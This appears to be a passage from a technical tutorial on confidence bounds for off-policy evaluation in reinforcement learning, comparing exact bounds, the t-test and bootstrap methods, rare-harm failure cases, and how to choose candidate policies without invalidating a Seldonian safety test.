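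The theorem also allows a separate cap cᵢ for each trajectory, which is useful when the data come from several behavior policies. Dividing each capped value Yᵢ by its own cap puts them all between 0 and 1, as the empirical Bernstein inequality requires. The estimate is the sum of Yᵢ/cᵢ divided by the sum of 1/cᵢ, so trajectories with lower caps get more weight. In practice, Thomas and colleagues use the same cap for all trajectories.

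A user who needs to know whether μ reaches a fixed minimum ρ can run the calculation backward. Write y for √ln(2/δ) and find the positive y that solves

[7c / (3(n − 1))] y² + √(2V_Y/n) y = Ȳ − ρ.

The confidence that μ is at least ρ is then 1 − 2exp(−y²), or zero if that expression is negative or no positive solution exists. For the three-dose log, with c fixed in advance at 5.832, the confidence that μ is at least 0.6 is 58%. The true value of 0.729 is well above 0.6, but 1,000 trajectories are too few to establish this with much confidence.

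### The mountain-car comparison

Thomas and colleagues compared the four bounds on a simplified version of mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Episodes lasted up to 20 steps. A mediocre policy generated 100,000 trajectories, and the evaluation policy was a modified version of that policy. The mean importance-weighted return was 0.191.

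| Bound | Depends on b | Allows several behavior policies | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated | No | Yes | 0.154 |
| Anderson | No | No | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein | As b/n | Yes, with one range for all | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | As b/√n | Yes | −5,831,000 |

The last two bounds are useless because a return between 0 and 1 always has an expected value of at least 0. Both figures follow from the formulas if b is about 1.5 × 10⁹. The paper's text gives b as about 10^9.4, or 2.5 × 10⁹, which would lower the bounds to about −216,000 and −9.7 million. The four methods rank in the same order with either value of b.

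The value of b can reach the billions even when the policies are not extreme. Thomas and colleagues found the largest ratio between the two policies' action probabilities and assumed it could occur at every step. A ratio of just under 2.9, multiplied over 20 steps, gives 1.5 × 10⁹, although the largest importance-weighted return in the log was only about 316.

With b = 1.5 × 10⁹, the number of trajectories that Hoeffding's inequality would need to reach 0.154 follows from setting its margin equal to 0.191 − 0.154 = 0.037:

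n = b² ln(1/δ) / (2 × 0.037²) ≈ 2.5 × 10²¹.

Collecting them at a million trajectories a second would take about 80 million years. The empirical Bernstein bound would need far fewer, but at least 350 billion, which is still too many to collect in practice. Even if 316 had been the largest possible value, Hoeffding's bound on the actual log would have been −1.03.

Anderson's result also shows how uneven the data were. With 100,000 trajectories, ε is 0.0043, so the bound replaces about 429 of the largest values with zeros. This reduces the mean from 0.191 to 0.055, so fewer than one trajectory in 200 supplied 71% of the estimate.

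The truncated bound did best with a cap of around 100, where its range term is only about 0.009. The rest of the 0.037 gap comes from the variance term and the part of the mean that the cap removed. Hoeffding's margin at c = 100 is 0.39, twice the sample mean, so the cap alone would not have produced this result.

Thomas also considered a bound based on the median of several group averages, which a few extreme values cannot shift far. But the bound requires the variance, and a guaranteed limit on the variance calculated from the log also depends on b.

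Even when these exact bounds perform well, they are conservative, meaning they are looser than the requested error rate requires. Thomas drew samples of 5 to 2,000 values from a skewed distribution and computed 95% lower bounds by Anderson's method and the truncated method, with a million trials. Neither bound ever exceeded the true mean, although an error rate of 5% would have been acceptable.

### When no largest value exists

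If actions are continuous, b can be infinite. Metelli and colleagues point out that this happens with normally distributed actions whenever the evaluation policy has a larger variance than the behavior policy. Hoeffding's inequality and the empirical Bernstein inequality then give no bound. Anderson's bound and the truncated bound still apply, since they only require the estimates to be nonnegative.

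Metelli and colleagues require only that the mean squared weight, M, be finite. For returns between 0 and 1, their bound is

μ ≥ X̄ − √((1 − δ)M / (δn)).

This bound is based on Cantelli's inequality, which limits one-sided deviations using only the variance. In the earlier 20-dose example, M is about 19,800 and the largest weight is about 127,000. With a million trajectories and δ = 0.05, the bound has a margin of 0.61, compared with 156 for Hoeffding's inequality.

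This bound depends more strongly on δ than Hoeffding's does, because it contains 1/δ instead of the logarithm of 1/δ. Reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.001 multiplies this margin by 7.3 but Hoeffding's by only 1.5. M is also rarely known exactly for trajectories. In the dosing example, the action probabilities are the same at every step, so M follows from the policies alone. Usually M also depends on the environment, which affects which situations arise. Estimating M from the logged data would make the bound approximate, and the estimate is likely to be too low for the same reason that the sample variance is.

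### Bounds from betting

Ian Waudby-Smith and Aaditya Ramdas developed a different kind of exact bound in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, published in 2024. To test whether μ could be as low as some number m, imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the estimates will exceed m. Each new estimate Xᵢ multiplies the gambler's capital by

1 + λᵢ(Xᵢ − m),

where λᵢ is the size of the bet. The gambler may set λᵢ on the basis of earlier estimates but not the current one.

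If μ is at most m, every bet is fair or unfavorable, so the expected capital never rises above $1. By Markov's inequality, the capital then has at most a 5% chance of ending at $20 or more. The test therefore rejects m at δ = 0.05 if the capital ends at $20 or more. The lower bound is the smallest m that the test does not reject.

For the three-dose log, betting can give a lower bound on μ of about 0.588, compared with 0.503 from Hoeffding's inequality and 0.513 from the empirical Bernstein bound. To test m = 0.588, suppose λ is 0.0455 throughout. Each estimate of 0 multiplies the capital by about 0.973, and each estimate of 5.832 multiplies it by about 1.239. After 875 estimates of 0 and 125 of 5.832, the capital is about $20, which is enough to rule out values of μ below roughly 0.588. However, this λ is the best one for that log, and a gambler has to choose the bet without knowing the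 log. Practical methods learn the size of the bet as the data come in and lose part of the improvement. In Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's simulations, the betting intervals were still narrower than those from Hoeffding's and Maurer and Pontil's inequalities.

The method suits importance-weighted returns because a lower bound does not require b. If the estimates are nonnegative and λ lies between 0 and 1/m, the capital cannot become negative, however large the estimates are. Because the capital grows by multiplication, the effect of a very large estimate is also limited. With m = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, an estimate of 3.16 multiplies the capital by 1.15, and one of 316 multiplies it by about 17. The second estimate is 100 times as large as the first, but its effect on the logarithm of the capital is only about 20 times as large. Betting therefore reduces the influence of extreme values without a fixed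 cap, so no data have to be set aside to choose one.

The trajectories need not be identically distributed, or even independent, as long as each estimate has an expected value of at most μ given the earlier ones. The log can therefore include trajectories from several behavior policies.

In 2025, Václav Voráček and Francesco Orabona improved the betting strategy for samples of a fixed size. Their method, STaR-Bets, recalculates the bet before each observation, based on the capital still needed and the number of observations left. They proved that, for variables with a known range, the width of the resulting intervals is optimal up to a factor that approaches 1 as the sample grows. In their experiments, the intervals were narrower than those of competing methods.

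### A tighter version of Anderson's bound

Anderson's bound allows for an error of ε at every point of the distribution at once, which is more than a bound on the mean requires. *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (Phan, Thomas, and Learned-Miller, 2021) shows how to avoid some of this excess.

Let H(x) be the true probability of a value of at least x. If H were known at each observed value, the lowest possible mean would be the sum of (xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁) × H(xᵢ), where x₁ ≤ … ≤ xₙ are the sorted observations and x₀ = 0. The values of H are unknown, but for any continuous distribution they behave like n random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The method can therefore draw many sets of n such numbers, calculate the lowest mean for each set and take the 5th percentile of the results. To guarantee the error rate, it also considers every other sample that a chosen ranking places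 at least as high as the observed one, and uses the lowest mean among them.

With a single observation x, the lowest mean is x times one uniform random number, and its 5th percentile is 0.05x. This is a valid bound by Markov's inequality. Anderson's formula gives 0 because ε is larger than 1 at this sample size.

Phan and two coauthors proved that every bound in this family is exact and that one of them is at least as tight as Anderson's for every sample. In simulations, that bound was substantially tighter for many distributions. Like Anderson's, these bounds require identically distributed values, so the data must come from a single behavior policy.

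The original paper contained an error in the proof of a lemma about how these probabilities behave for distributions that are not continuous. One step fails when the distribution has a jump, meaning that a single value has positive probability. Phan replaced the proof in a November 2021 erratum, and the lemma still holds. Jumps matter for off-policy evaluation because importance-weighted returns often have one at zero, as in the three-dose example.

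### An exact bound for weighted estimates

The bounds so far use ordinary importance sampling, although weighted importance sampling usually has a much smaller error. The obstacle is its bias toward the behavior policy's return. Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2021), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, derived an exact lower bound that corrects for this bias, for problems with a single decision. Self-normalized importance weighting is another name for weighted importance sampling. With probability at least 1 − δ,

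μ ≥ B × (V̂ − ε) − √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)),

where V̂ is the weighted estimate and any negative result counts as zero. The formula holds for δ up to about 0.27. Here ε is a new quantity, unrelated to Anderson's.

Each of the three corrections addresses a different source of error. ε measures how much the estimate could change if one logged action had turned out differently, so it is large when a few trajectories hold most of the total weight. B is a factor between 0 and 1 that corrects for the bias. The last term accounts for randomness in which situations appear in the log. It has the form of Hoeffding's margin with a range of 1, however large the weights are.

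ε and B both depend on averages over actions that the behavior policy might have taken. Since the user knows both policies, a computer can redraw an action for every logged situation, calculate the new weights and repeat. This requires no model of the rewards. The simulation adds a small error of its own, which the user can limit by running it for longer and has to include in the stated confidence.

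Unlike an uncorrected weighted estimate, B also protects against missing support. In the earlier example, where the log lacks one of the evaluation policy's two equally likely actions, the weighted estimate is 1, twice the true value of 0.5. But every weight is 0.5, so the weights sum to half the number of trajectories, B is about 0.5, and the bound stays below the true value.

Kuzborskij and colleagues tested the bound on artificial classification problems, in which an action is a predicted label and the reward is 1 for a correct label. With 10,000 records and an effective sample size of 655, their bound was considerably tighter than three other finite-sample bounds at δ of 0.1 or less. All four bounds stayed below the true value in all 100 repetitions. An approximate bound based on empirical likelihood, whose guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples, came much closer to the true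 value but exceeded it too often at small δ.

They also used each bound to choose among three policies, one of which was nearly perfect. With 5,000 records, choosing the policy with the highest self-normalized bound gave an average reward of 1.000 on new data. An ordinary importance-sampling bound with smoothed weights gave 0.710, and only 0.900 with 20,000 records. A simpler bound for the self-normalized estimate, based on Chebyshev's inequality, was too loose to select any policy at any of the three sample sizes. The self-normalized bound had a smaller advantage on eight real data sets, where the smoothed bound matched it to within 0.01 on five and was clearly worse on three. The comparison did not include the truncated bound with its cap chosen on separate data, so it does not show whether that bound is tighter than the self-normalized one.

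This paper also needed a correction. The first proof of the bias term assumed that raising the weights could never lower the sum of the weighted rewards. This assumption can fail because the logged action determines both the weight and the reward. It is still unknown whether the original formula is correct. The corrected proof uses a smaller B and requires that in every situation exactly one action earn a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. With 5,000 artificial records, the change reduced B from about 0.99 to 0.96 for the best policy. On the smallest real data set, which has 1,484 records, B for one of the other policies fell from 0.82 to 0.56.

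The new condition fits classification, where one label is correct, but it excludes many safety constraints. If a reward of 1 means that no harm occurred, the condition requires exactly one harmless action in every situation. A patient, however, may have several safe doses or none. Kuzborskij and colleagues expect that similar techniques could give bounds for sequences of decisions, but they leave this to future work.

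## Student's t-test and the bootstrap

An approximate bound uses the log to estimate how far the sample mean is likely to be from the true mean and treats that estimate as correct. The margin is therefore much smaller than an exact bound's, but the error rate is only roughly δ. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) proposed two approximate bounds for importance-weighted returns, one based on Student's t-test and one on the bootstrap.

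### The t-test bound

The t-test gives the lower bound

μ ≥ X̄ − t × s/√n.

Here s is the standard deviation of the n importance-weighted returns in the log. The standard error, s/√n, estimates how much the sample mean varies from one log to another. The multiplier t is the 100(1 − δ)th percentile of Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. At δ = 0.05, t is 1.73 for 20 trajectories and 1.66 for 100, and it approaches the normal distribution's value of 1.645 as the log grows. The larger multiplier for small logs compensates for the error in using s to estimate the true standard deviation.

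In the earlier three-dose log of 1,000 trajectories, s is 1.93 and the standard error is 0.061. The margin is therefore 0.100 and the lower bound is 0.629. Hoeffding's inequality gave 0.503 for the same log, and the best possible bet gave 0.588.

The empirical Bernstein bound also uses the spread of the data, but it subtracts 2.72 standard errors where the t-test subtracts 1.65, plus another term for the possible range b. The t-test bound does not depend on b, so it remains usable when b is in the billions. However, it does not account for extreme values that could occur but are missing from the log.

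### What the central limit theorem justifies

The usual justification for the t-test is the central limit theorem, which applies to independent values from a single distribution with a finite variance σ². As n grows, the distribution of √n(X̄ − μ) approaches a normal distribution with variance σ², whatever the shape of the original distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, note that the result still holds when s replaces the unknown σ. The error rate of the t-test bound therefore approaches δ, but the theorem does not show how close it is for a log of 100 or even 100,000 trajectories.

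Phan and two coauthors point out that Student's t-test is strictly valid at a finite sample size only if the values are normally distributed. Importance-weighted returns are far from normal, since they are never negative and most are often close to zero. A common rule of thumb is that the t-test is acceptable with more than 30 values, but the mean of importance-weighted returns can still have a skewed distribution in much larger samples.

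The speed of convergence depends mainly on the skewness γ, which is the average cubed deviation from the mean divided by the cube of the standard deviation. It is positive for a distribution with a long upper tail and negative for one with a long lower tail. A standard refinement of the central limit theorem, the Edgeworth expansion, gives the error rate of a 95% lower bound from the t-test as approximately

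0.05 − 0.11γ/√n,

as long as γ/√n is small. For the error rate to be within half a percentage point of 5%, n must be about 490γ². The three-dose estimates have a skewness of 2.3 and need about 2,500 trajectories. In the 20-dose example, with every return close to 1, the skewness is about 730 and the requirement is about 260 million.

Convergence can also be slow on real data. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) describes a data set of 1,664 values from the telephone company Verizon, for which the t interval missed the true mean on one side 39% more often than it should. According to the article, the central limit theorem requires a sample size of 5,000 or more for a moderately skewed population.

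### The bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap

The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, replaces the normal distribution with a simulation. It treats the log as the whole population and draws n values from it at random, with replacement, to make a new log. The new log has the same length, but some trajectories appear in it several times and others not at all. Repeating this many times shows how much the mean would vary between logs if the original log were representative.

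The simplest version, the percentile bootstrap, sorts the resampled means and takes the 5th percentile as the 95% lower bound. Thomas and colleagues used Efron's 1987 refinement, the bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap, which chooses the percentile based on the shape of the data instead of always using the 5th.

The procedure begins by drawing 2,000 resamples, the number that practitioners recommend, and sorting their means. It then finds the share of these means that lie below the original mean X̄ and converts it to a position on the normal curve:

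z₀ = Φ⁻¹(share below X̄),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This is the bias correction. It is zero when exactly half of the means lie below X̄ and positive when more than half do.

The next step computes the acceleration, which allows for the standard error changing as the true mean changes. Let yᵢ be the mean of the log without its ith value, and let ȳ be the average of all n of these means. Then

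a = Σ(ȳ − yᵢ)³ / (6 [Σ(ȳ − yᵢ)²]^(3/2)).

When the quantity of interest is a mean, as here, this equals the skewness of the sample divided by 6√n. Both corrections enter the formula

z_L = z₀ − (z − z₀) / (1 + a(z − z₀)),

where z is Φ⁻¹(1 − δ), or 1.645 for a 95% bound. The lower bound is the resampled mean at the 100Φ(z_L)th percentile, with interpolation between the two nearest means. If z₀ and a are both zero, this is the 5th percentile, as in the simple version.

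Suppose a sample of 20 values has a mean of 100, a standard deviation of 70.7 and a skewness of 1.4. About 52% of the resampled means are then below 100, so z₀ is about 0.05, and a is also about 0.05. This gives a z_L of −1.42, so the lower bound is at the 7.8th percentile, between the 156th and 157th smallest of the 2,000 means. The bound is roughly 79, compared with 73 from the t-test. BCa gives the higher bound because the distribution appears to have a long upper tail, which would make the 5th percentile of the resampled means too cautious.

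A bootstrap resample can contain only values that are already in the log. Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2017) therefore class bootstrap bounds as only "semi-safe", the 2015 term for quasi-Seldonian, in *Bootstrapping with Models*. The bootstrap has strong guarantees as n approaches infinity but none for a finite sample.

### The gamma experiment

Thomas and colleagues measured the error rates of three lower bounds on the mean, using samples from a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 50. They chose this distribution, whose mean is 100, because it has a heavy upper tail like that of importance-weighted returns. For sample sizes from 20 to 2,000, they computed each 95% bound in 100,000 trials and counted how often it was above 100.

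The truncated exact bound was never too high. The t-test bound was too high in fewer than 5% of trials when samples were small, and its error rate rose toward 5% as they grew. BCa's error rate stayed close to 5% at every sample size. The t-test result fits the Edgeworth formula, which predicts an error rate of about 1.5% for 20 values, 3.9% for 200 and 4.7% for 2,000.

For this distribution, BCa's error rate is just below the permitted level, while the exact bound's is zero. But the distribution has a skewness of only 1.4, compared with about 730 in the 20-dose example. The experiment shows that BCa can correct for a moderate upper tail, but it provides little evidence about long trajectories, where a log may contain none of the values that make up most of the mean.

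### Why the direction of skew matters

When a distribution has a long upper tail, the sample mean and standard deviation tend to be too high or too low together. If a log contains too many large values, its mean is above μ, but those values also raise s and widen the margin, so the lower bound often stays below μ. If it contains too few, s is small and the margin is narrow, but the mean is already below μ, so the bound is too. The t-test's lower bound therefore tends to be conservative for such distributions.

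When the distribution has a long lower tail, a log that by chance contains too few of the rare low values has a mean above μ and a standard deviation that is too small. Both errors make the lower bound too high. An upper bound is cautious for a long lower tail and overconfident for a long upper one.

Hanna and colleagues encountered this in experiments with negative rewards. In preliminary tests, bootstrapping the importance-weighted returns gave overconfident lower bounds until they rescaled the returns to between 0 and 1. Most importance weights are close to zero and pull the estimate toward zero, which was better than any achievable return before rescaling but the worst possible return afterward.

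Tests of two-sided intervals and upper bounds fit the same pattern:

- *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (2025) reports that, for exponential data with a skewness of 2, small-sample intervals from both the t-test and BCa contain the true mean significantly less often than they should. Since the gamma experiment found few errors at the lower end for a similar distribution, the extra misses probably come mostly from the upper end.
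- *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable* (2019) compares upper bounds on several distributions. For one with a long upper tail, the t-test bound tended to be lower than the bound that the paper proposes, and the paper describes the t interval as sometimes too tight to guarantee its stated confidence.

In a safety test, rare harms can skew the weighted returns downward, while large importance weights can skew them upward. Let C be 1 for a harmful trajectory and 0 otherwise, so that the weighted return is w(1 − C). Suppose 1% of trajectories are harmful regardless of the actions taken, and the behavior policy chooses between two actions with equal probability. If the evaluation policy is identical, every weight is 1 and the skewness is −9.8. If its probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45 instead, the skewness is −0.1 over five steps and 1.3 over 20.

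The t-test is therefore least safe for rare harms when the new policy is close to the old one or when the user can observe the new policy directly. Importance sampling is also most accurate in these cases. A user who sees stable weights and a small standard error could easily trust the approximate bound, even though a few harms missing from the data could make it far too optimistic.

### A harm that never appears in the log

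Suppose a policy causes harm in 1% of trajectories, but the user will accept at most 0.5%. The policy is unsafe, so a test with δ = 5% should pass it in at most 5% of data sets. The user observes the policy directly for 100 trajectories, so no weighting is needed.

The probability that none of the 100 trajectories is harmful is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. When none is harmful, every value of C is zero, so the sample mean and standard deviation are zero and the t-test's upper bound on the harm rate is 0. Every bootstrap resample is also all zeros, so the bootstrap's upper bound is 0 at any percentile. (The BCa formulas are undefined here because the acceleration is 0/0.) Both methods therefore pass the policy, which gives them an error rate of at least 37%, more than seven times the permitted level.

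Other bounds give very different answers for the same harmless log:

| Method | 95% upper bound on the harm rate | Passes a limit of 0.5%? |
|---|---|---|
| t-test | 0 | Yes |
| Bootstrap | 0 | Yes |
| Wilson score | 2.6% | No |
| Exact binomial | 2.95% | No |
| Hoeffding | 12.2% | No |

The exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) bound is the harm rate p at which the log would have only a 5% chance of containing no harm. Solving (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 2.95%. Hoeffding's inequality is also valid, but its bound is about four times as high. Phan et al. show that their bound becomes the Clopper-Pearson bound when every value is 0 or 1. The Wilson score interval is approximate, but it calculates the variance from each candidate harm rate, so its width does not fall to zero when the log contains no harm.

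The t-test can fail even more often in this example. If the true harm rate is just above 0.5%, 61% of logs with 100 trajectories contain no harm, and the t-test passes the policy on all of them. With 600 trajectories, it passes the policy whenever at most one trajectory is harmful, which happens about 20% of the time. These are failures even though the policy barely exceeds the limit, because δ is supposed to bound the probability of passing any unsafe policy.

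Bowyer and colleagues found the same weakness in benchmark tests of language models. They drew true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1, simulated data sets of 3 to 100 questions, and checked how often each type of interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the central limit theorem contained it only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap was also poorly calibrated, while the Wilson interval did well. These results average over all success rates, most of which are far from 0 and 1, so they understate the problem for a rare harm.

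The Clopper-Pearson bound is a simple solution when the user observes the new policy directly and labels each trajectory harmful or harmless. It generally does not apply to importance-weighted data, because the weights turn the two labels into many different values.

### The case for approximate bounds

Thomas and colleagues defend approximate bounds by citing two studies that predict coronary heart disease as high-risk applications of BCa. They also argue that the assumption of normality may be minor compared with one that every method in the paper relies on, that the environment will behave in the future as it did when the log was collected. If the environment changes, the exact bound's guarantee is also only approximate.

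They also report low error rates in their own experiments, where δ was 5%. The algorithms never wrongly declared a policy safe in the gridworld or in an advertising simulation based on real data. In mountain car, the error rate was below 0.6% with each of the three bounds.

These results are weaker evidence than they appear. This error can occur only when a candidate is unsafe, and the algorithms searched for candidates predicted to pass, so a low error rate may mean that most candidates were safe. The advertising results come from only 10 independent trials, and by the exact binomial bound, zero failures in 10 trials is consistent with up to 26% of such trials containing an error. None of the experiments tested a rare harm, and the returns were between 0 and 1 and importance-weighted, which tends to produce the upper tail that makes a t-test lower bound conservative.

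Medical practice supports using the t-test and the bootstrap for many averages, but statisticians use a different method for events that never appear in the data. When a trial of n patients records no cases of a side effect, they calculate an upper bound on its rate instead of concluding that the rate is zero. They often use the rule of three, which takes 3/n as the 95% upper bound. For 100 patients this gives 3%, close to the exact 2.95%.

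The argument about a changing environment shows that exact bounds have limits, but it doesn't show that approximate bounds are safe, because a changing environment causes error in both and an approximate bound adds its own. Thomas and colleagues (2019) set a useful example for designers who use approximate bounds by beginning the pseudocode of their t-test regression algorithm with a list of its assumptions, including that the sample statistic is normally distributed. A user who wants to limit a rare harm can see from such a list that the normality assumption is false in their case.

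### Bootstrapping with a learned model

The bootstrap can be applied to any estimate, not only to a mean of importance-weighted returns. Hanna and colleagues used this flexibility to reduce the variance caused by the importance weights. Their procedure draws 2,000 resamples of whole trajectories and estimates the new policy's expected return from each. It uses the percentile bootstrap, so the 95% lower bound is the 100th smallest estimate.

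Hanna and colleagues tested two ways of computing the estimate. Model-based bootstrapping fits a model of the environment to each resample, simulates the evaluation policy in that model and averages the simulated returns, without using importance weights. Weighted doubly robust bootstrapping combines weighted per-decision importance sampling with a control variate from a model. They fitted that model only once, to the full log, to save computation.

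In this version of mountain car, a random policy generated the log, and the evaluation policy took about 35 steps to reach the goal. In CliffWorld, the other task, an agent moved through a continuous space while avoiding cliffs. Both new methods generally found tighter lower bounds with less data than bootstrapped importance sampling. Their error rates were far below 5% in mountain car and near 5% in CliffWorld, although every method could exceed 5% when the log contained just two trajectories. The tightness comparison averages only the bounds below the true value, so it is incomplete without the error rates.

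The model lowers the variance, but it can be wrong. If an action is missing from the log, the algorithm has to assume what that action would do. In the mountain-car model, an untried action was assumed to leave the car where it was. Because the car loses one point per step, this assumption made unfamiliar actions look bad and the bound cautious. A more optimistic assumption could have made the bound too high. More data can reduce this error by covering the missing actions.

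More data does not help if the true environment lies outside the family of models that the algorithm can fit. Hanna and colleagues deliberately created this situation in CliffWorld, where motion follows linear equations. One version of the algorithm fitted linear models, and another used squares and cubes of the position and velocity but left out the linear terms. The second version quickly settled on a lower bound that was safe but overly conservative, well below the true value.

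A model that overestimates the return would be dangerous. If the overestimate stays fixed as the log grows, the resampled estimates cluster more and more tightly around the wrong value. The lower bound eventually exceeds the true return on almost every log, so the error rate approaches 100% instead of δ.

Hanna and colleagues derived a limit on the size of the model's error:

|V̂ − V| ≤ 2L r_max √(2K).

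V̂ and V are the model's estimate and the true expected return, L is the number of steps, and r_max is the largest reward. K is a Kullback-Leibler divergence that measures how much trajectories in the model differ from those in the real environment under the evaluation policy. It is estimated from the log with importance weights. In principle, subtracting this limit from the lower bound would make the bound safe again. But if L × r_max is 1, a divergence of only 0.01 already gives a limit of 0.28. The standard form of the inequality in the proof would halve this to 0.14, which is still a large deduction from a return between 0 and 1. Hanna and colleagues therefore use the result only as a guide to when a model is risky. They suggest checking the model's predictions on held-out data, with importance weights to emphasize the situations that the new policy would encounter.

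The weighted doubly robust estimate approaches the true value as data accumulates, even if the model is wrong. But a bad model can still loosen the bound. With the incorrect CliffWorld model, this method did worse than weighted per-decision importance sampling alone until the log was fairly large. Hanna and colleagues recommend the doubly robust method when the model's quality is unknown, and exact bounds when safety is essential and there is enough data. They say the model-based method may be the only option when the behavior policy is unknown, as with records of doctors' decisions.

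*Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning* (Radi, Hanna and colleagues, 2021) applied these bounds to policies that were still learning. In each of 10 rounds on mountain car, the algorithm received 300 new trajectories, trained on 20 of them and used the other 280 to test whether its policy was better than the behavior policy, which had produced the data. With Double DQN as the learning method, the model-based and doubly robust bounds both detected an improvement by the fourth round. Bootstrapped weighted importance sampling never detected one, because the learned policy had moved too far from the behavior policy. The 5% error rate applies to a single test and not to the whole sequence, because each round, even with fresh test data, was another chance for an unsafe policy to pass.

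Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, note that Hanna and colleagues did not prove that their intervals become accurate as the log grows. Wang and Li's method simulates entirely new logs from the fitted model, using the behavior policy, and recomputes the estimate for each one. They prove that the intervals from this method approach the intended confidence level as the log grows, if the environment has finitely many states and actions and the log can contain every situation and action that the new policy needs.

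That guarantee also applies only in the limit, and the method performed poorly on small logs in one of their tests. The task was to cross a grid beside a cliff, with a penalty of 50 for falling and 1 for any other move. Over 100 repetitions, the method's 95% intervals contained the true value 72% of the time with 50 trajectories, 86% with 100, 88% with 200 and 95% with 500. Resampling whole trajectories gave 93% with 50 trajectories and at least that with more. Wang and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the difference between the two policies.

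A model built from counts, like theirs, also has the weakness shown in the rare-harm example. It assigns zero probability to any outcome that never occurred in the log. If the log contains no falls from a certain square, no simulated log will contain one either, however many the computer generates.

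## Choosing a policy without spoiling the safety test

The bounds in the last two sections hold for an evaluation policy that the user fixed before looking at the test data. A learning algorithm has to use data to choose its policy, and choosing it with the test data can invalidate the bound.

### Why each extra candidate costs confidence

An algorithm that tests k unsafe policies on the same log and returns any that passes can have an error rate as high as kδ. This limit comes from the union bound, by which the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities.

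The true rate depends on how much the errors overlap. With ten unsafe policies at δ = 0.05, it stays near 5% if the policies are almost identical, because they all pass on the same unlucky logs. It is 40% if the tests are independent, and 50% only if no two policies ever pass on the same log. A user rarely knows which case applies, so a guarantee for k policies has to allow for kδ.

### Splitting the data

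The 2015 policy-improvement algorithm avoids the problem by splitting the data, as described earlier, so that only one candidate reaches the safety test. Thomas and colleagues put one fifth of the trajectories in a training set, used to choose the candidate, and four fifths in a test set.

Any learning method could supply the candidate, but one that fails the test is useless. The search therefore scores each policy π by

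f(π) = the estimated return of π, if its predicted lower bound is at least ρ,

f(π) = the predicted lower bound, otherwise.

Here ρ is the lowest expected return the user will accept, and the estimated return comes from weighted importance sampling. The prediction uses the training set's mean and standard deviation but the test set's sample size. Suppose 200 training trajectories have importance-weighted returns with a mean of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 1, and ρ is 0.45. With 800 test trajectories, the t-test's margin would be 0.058, so the predicted bound is 0.462 and the policy should pass. A margin based on the 200 training trajectories would be 0.117, and the search would wrongly reject the policy.

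This search can overfit. With few training trajectories, it tends to find a policy whose predicted bound is high by luck and which then fails the test. The guarantee still holds, but the algorithm returns NSF when a more modest candidate might have passed. Thomas and colleagues' remedy is to mix the new policy π with the initial policy π₀:

μ(a|s) = απ(a|s) + (1 − α)π₀(a|s), with α between 0 and 1.

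If π₀ gives an action a probability of 0.4 and α is 0.5, the mixed policy must give it a probability between 0.2 and 0.7. Mixing also limits the importance weights. Suppose π₀ chooses between two actions with equal probability and π always picks the first. Over 20 steps, the mean squared weight for π is about a million. With α = 0.1, the mixed policy has probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, and the mean squared weight is 1.22.

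The algorithm chooses α by cross-validation. It divides the training set into up to 20 parts, searches for a policy on all parts but one, and scores that policy with f on the part it left out. After repeating this for every part, it picks the α with the highest average score and searches once more on the whole training set. In mountain car, cross-validation reduced the number of trajectories the exact bound needed from 900 to 400 for an improvement in the policy.

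*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) also splits the data, but it keeps the candidate close to the baseline policy by letting the candidate abstain in some situations, where the baseline is used instead.

Using a fifth of the data to choose a policy widens the safety test's margin by only about 12%. The bigger drawback is that the result depends on a single candidate, chosen using only that fifth. If the candidate fails, the algorithm cannot try the runner-up on the same test set unless it corrects for running a second test.

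### Testing a fixed list of candidates

A user who has ℓ candidate policies can test each one on the whole log at level δ/ℓ. By the union bound, the probability that any unsafe policy passes is then at most δ, and the user may choose freely among those that pass. The list of candidates must not depend on the log, so candidates trained on the log would need separate test data.

The stricter level requires a wider margin, which more data can offset. For δ = 0.05 and large logs, the cost is:

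| Tests | Level of each test | t-test critical value | Data needed, t-test | Data needed, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.64 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 2.33 | 2.0 times | 1.5 times |
| 28 | 0.0018 | 2.91 | 3.1 times | 2.1 times |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 3.89 | 5.6 times | 3.3 times |

The row with 28 tests corresponds to 27 candidates and one baseline, as in the insulin experiments. The margin is proportional to the critical value divided by √n, so the data needed for a given margin grows with the square of the critical value. Going from one test to 28 raises the critical value from 1.64 to 2.91, which requires (2.91/1.64)², or about 3.1, times as much data.

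By this measure alone, splitting the log requires less data than testing several candidates. Testing one candidate on four fifths of the log requires 1.25 times the data, while testing even two candidates at δ/2 requires 1.4 times. But if choosing a good candidate takes half the log, splitting doubles the requirement, as does testing five candidates.

The t-test is also less reliable at strict levels, because the normal approximation is worse far out in the tail. For 1,000 values with a skewness of −1, the Edgeworth expansion gives an error rate of about 5.3% for a test at 5%. For a test at 0.18%, it gives 0.23%, which is 30% too high.

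### Choosing a teammate's policy

*Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed list of candidate policies for agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar teammates, such as a warehouse robot that has to avoid robots running another company's software. The user supplies a log, the candidate policies and the types of behavior the teammates might follow. The algorithm tests each candidate at δ/ℓ for every constraint and selects the passing candidate with the highest estimated return.

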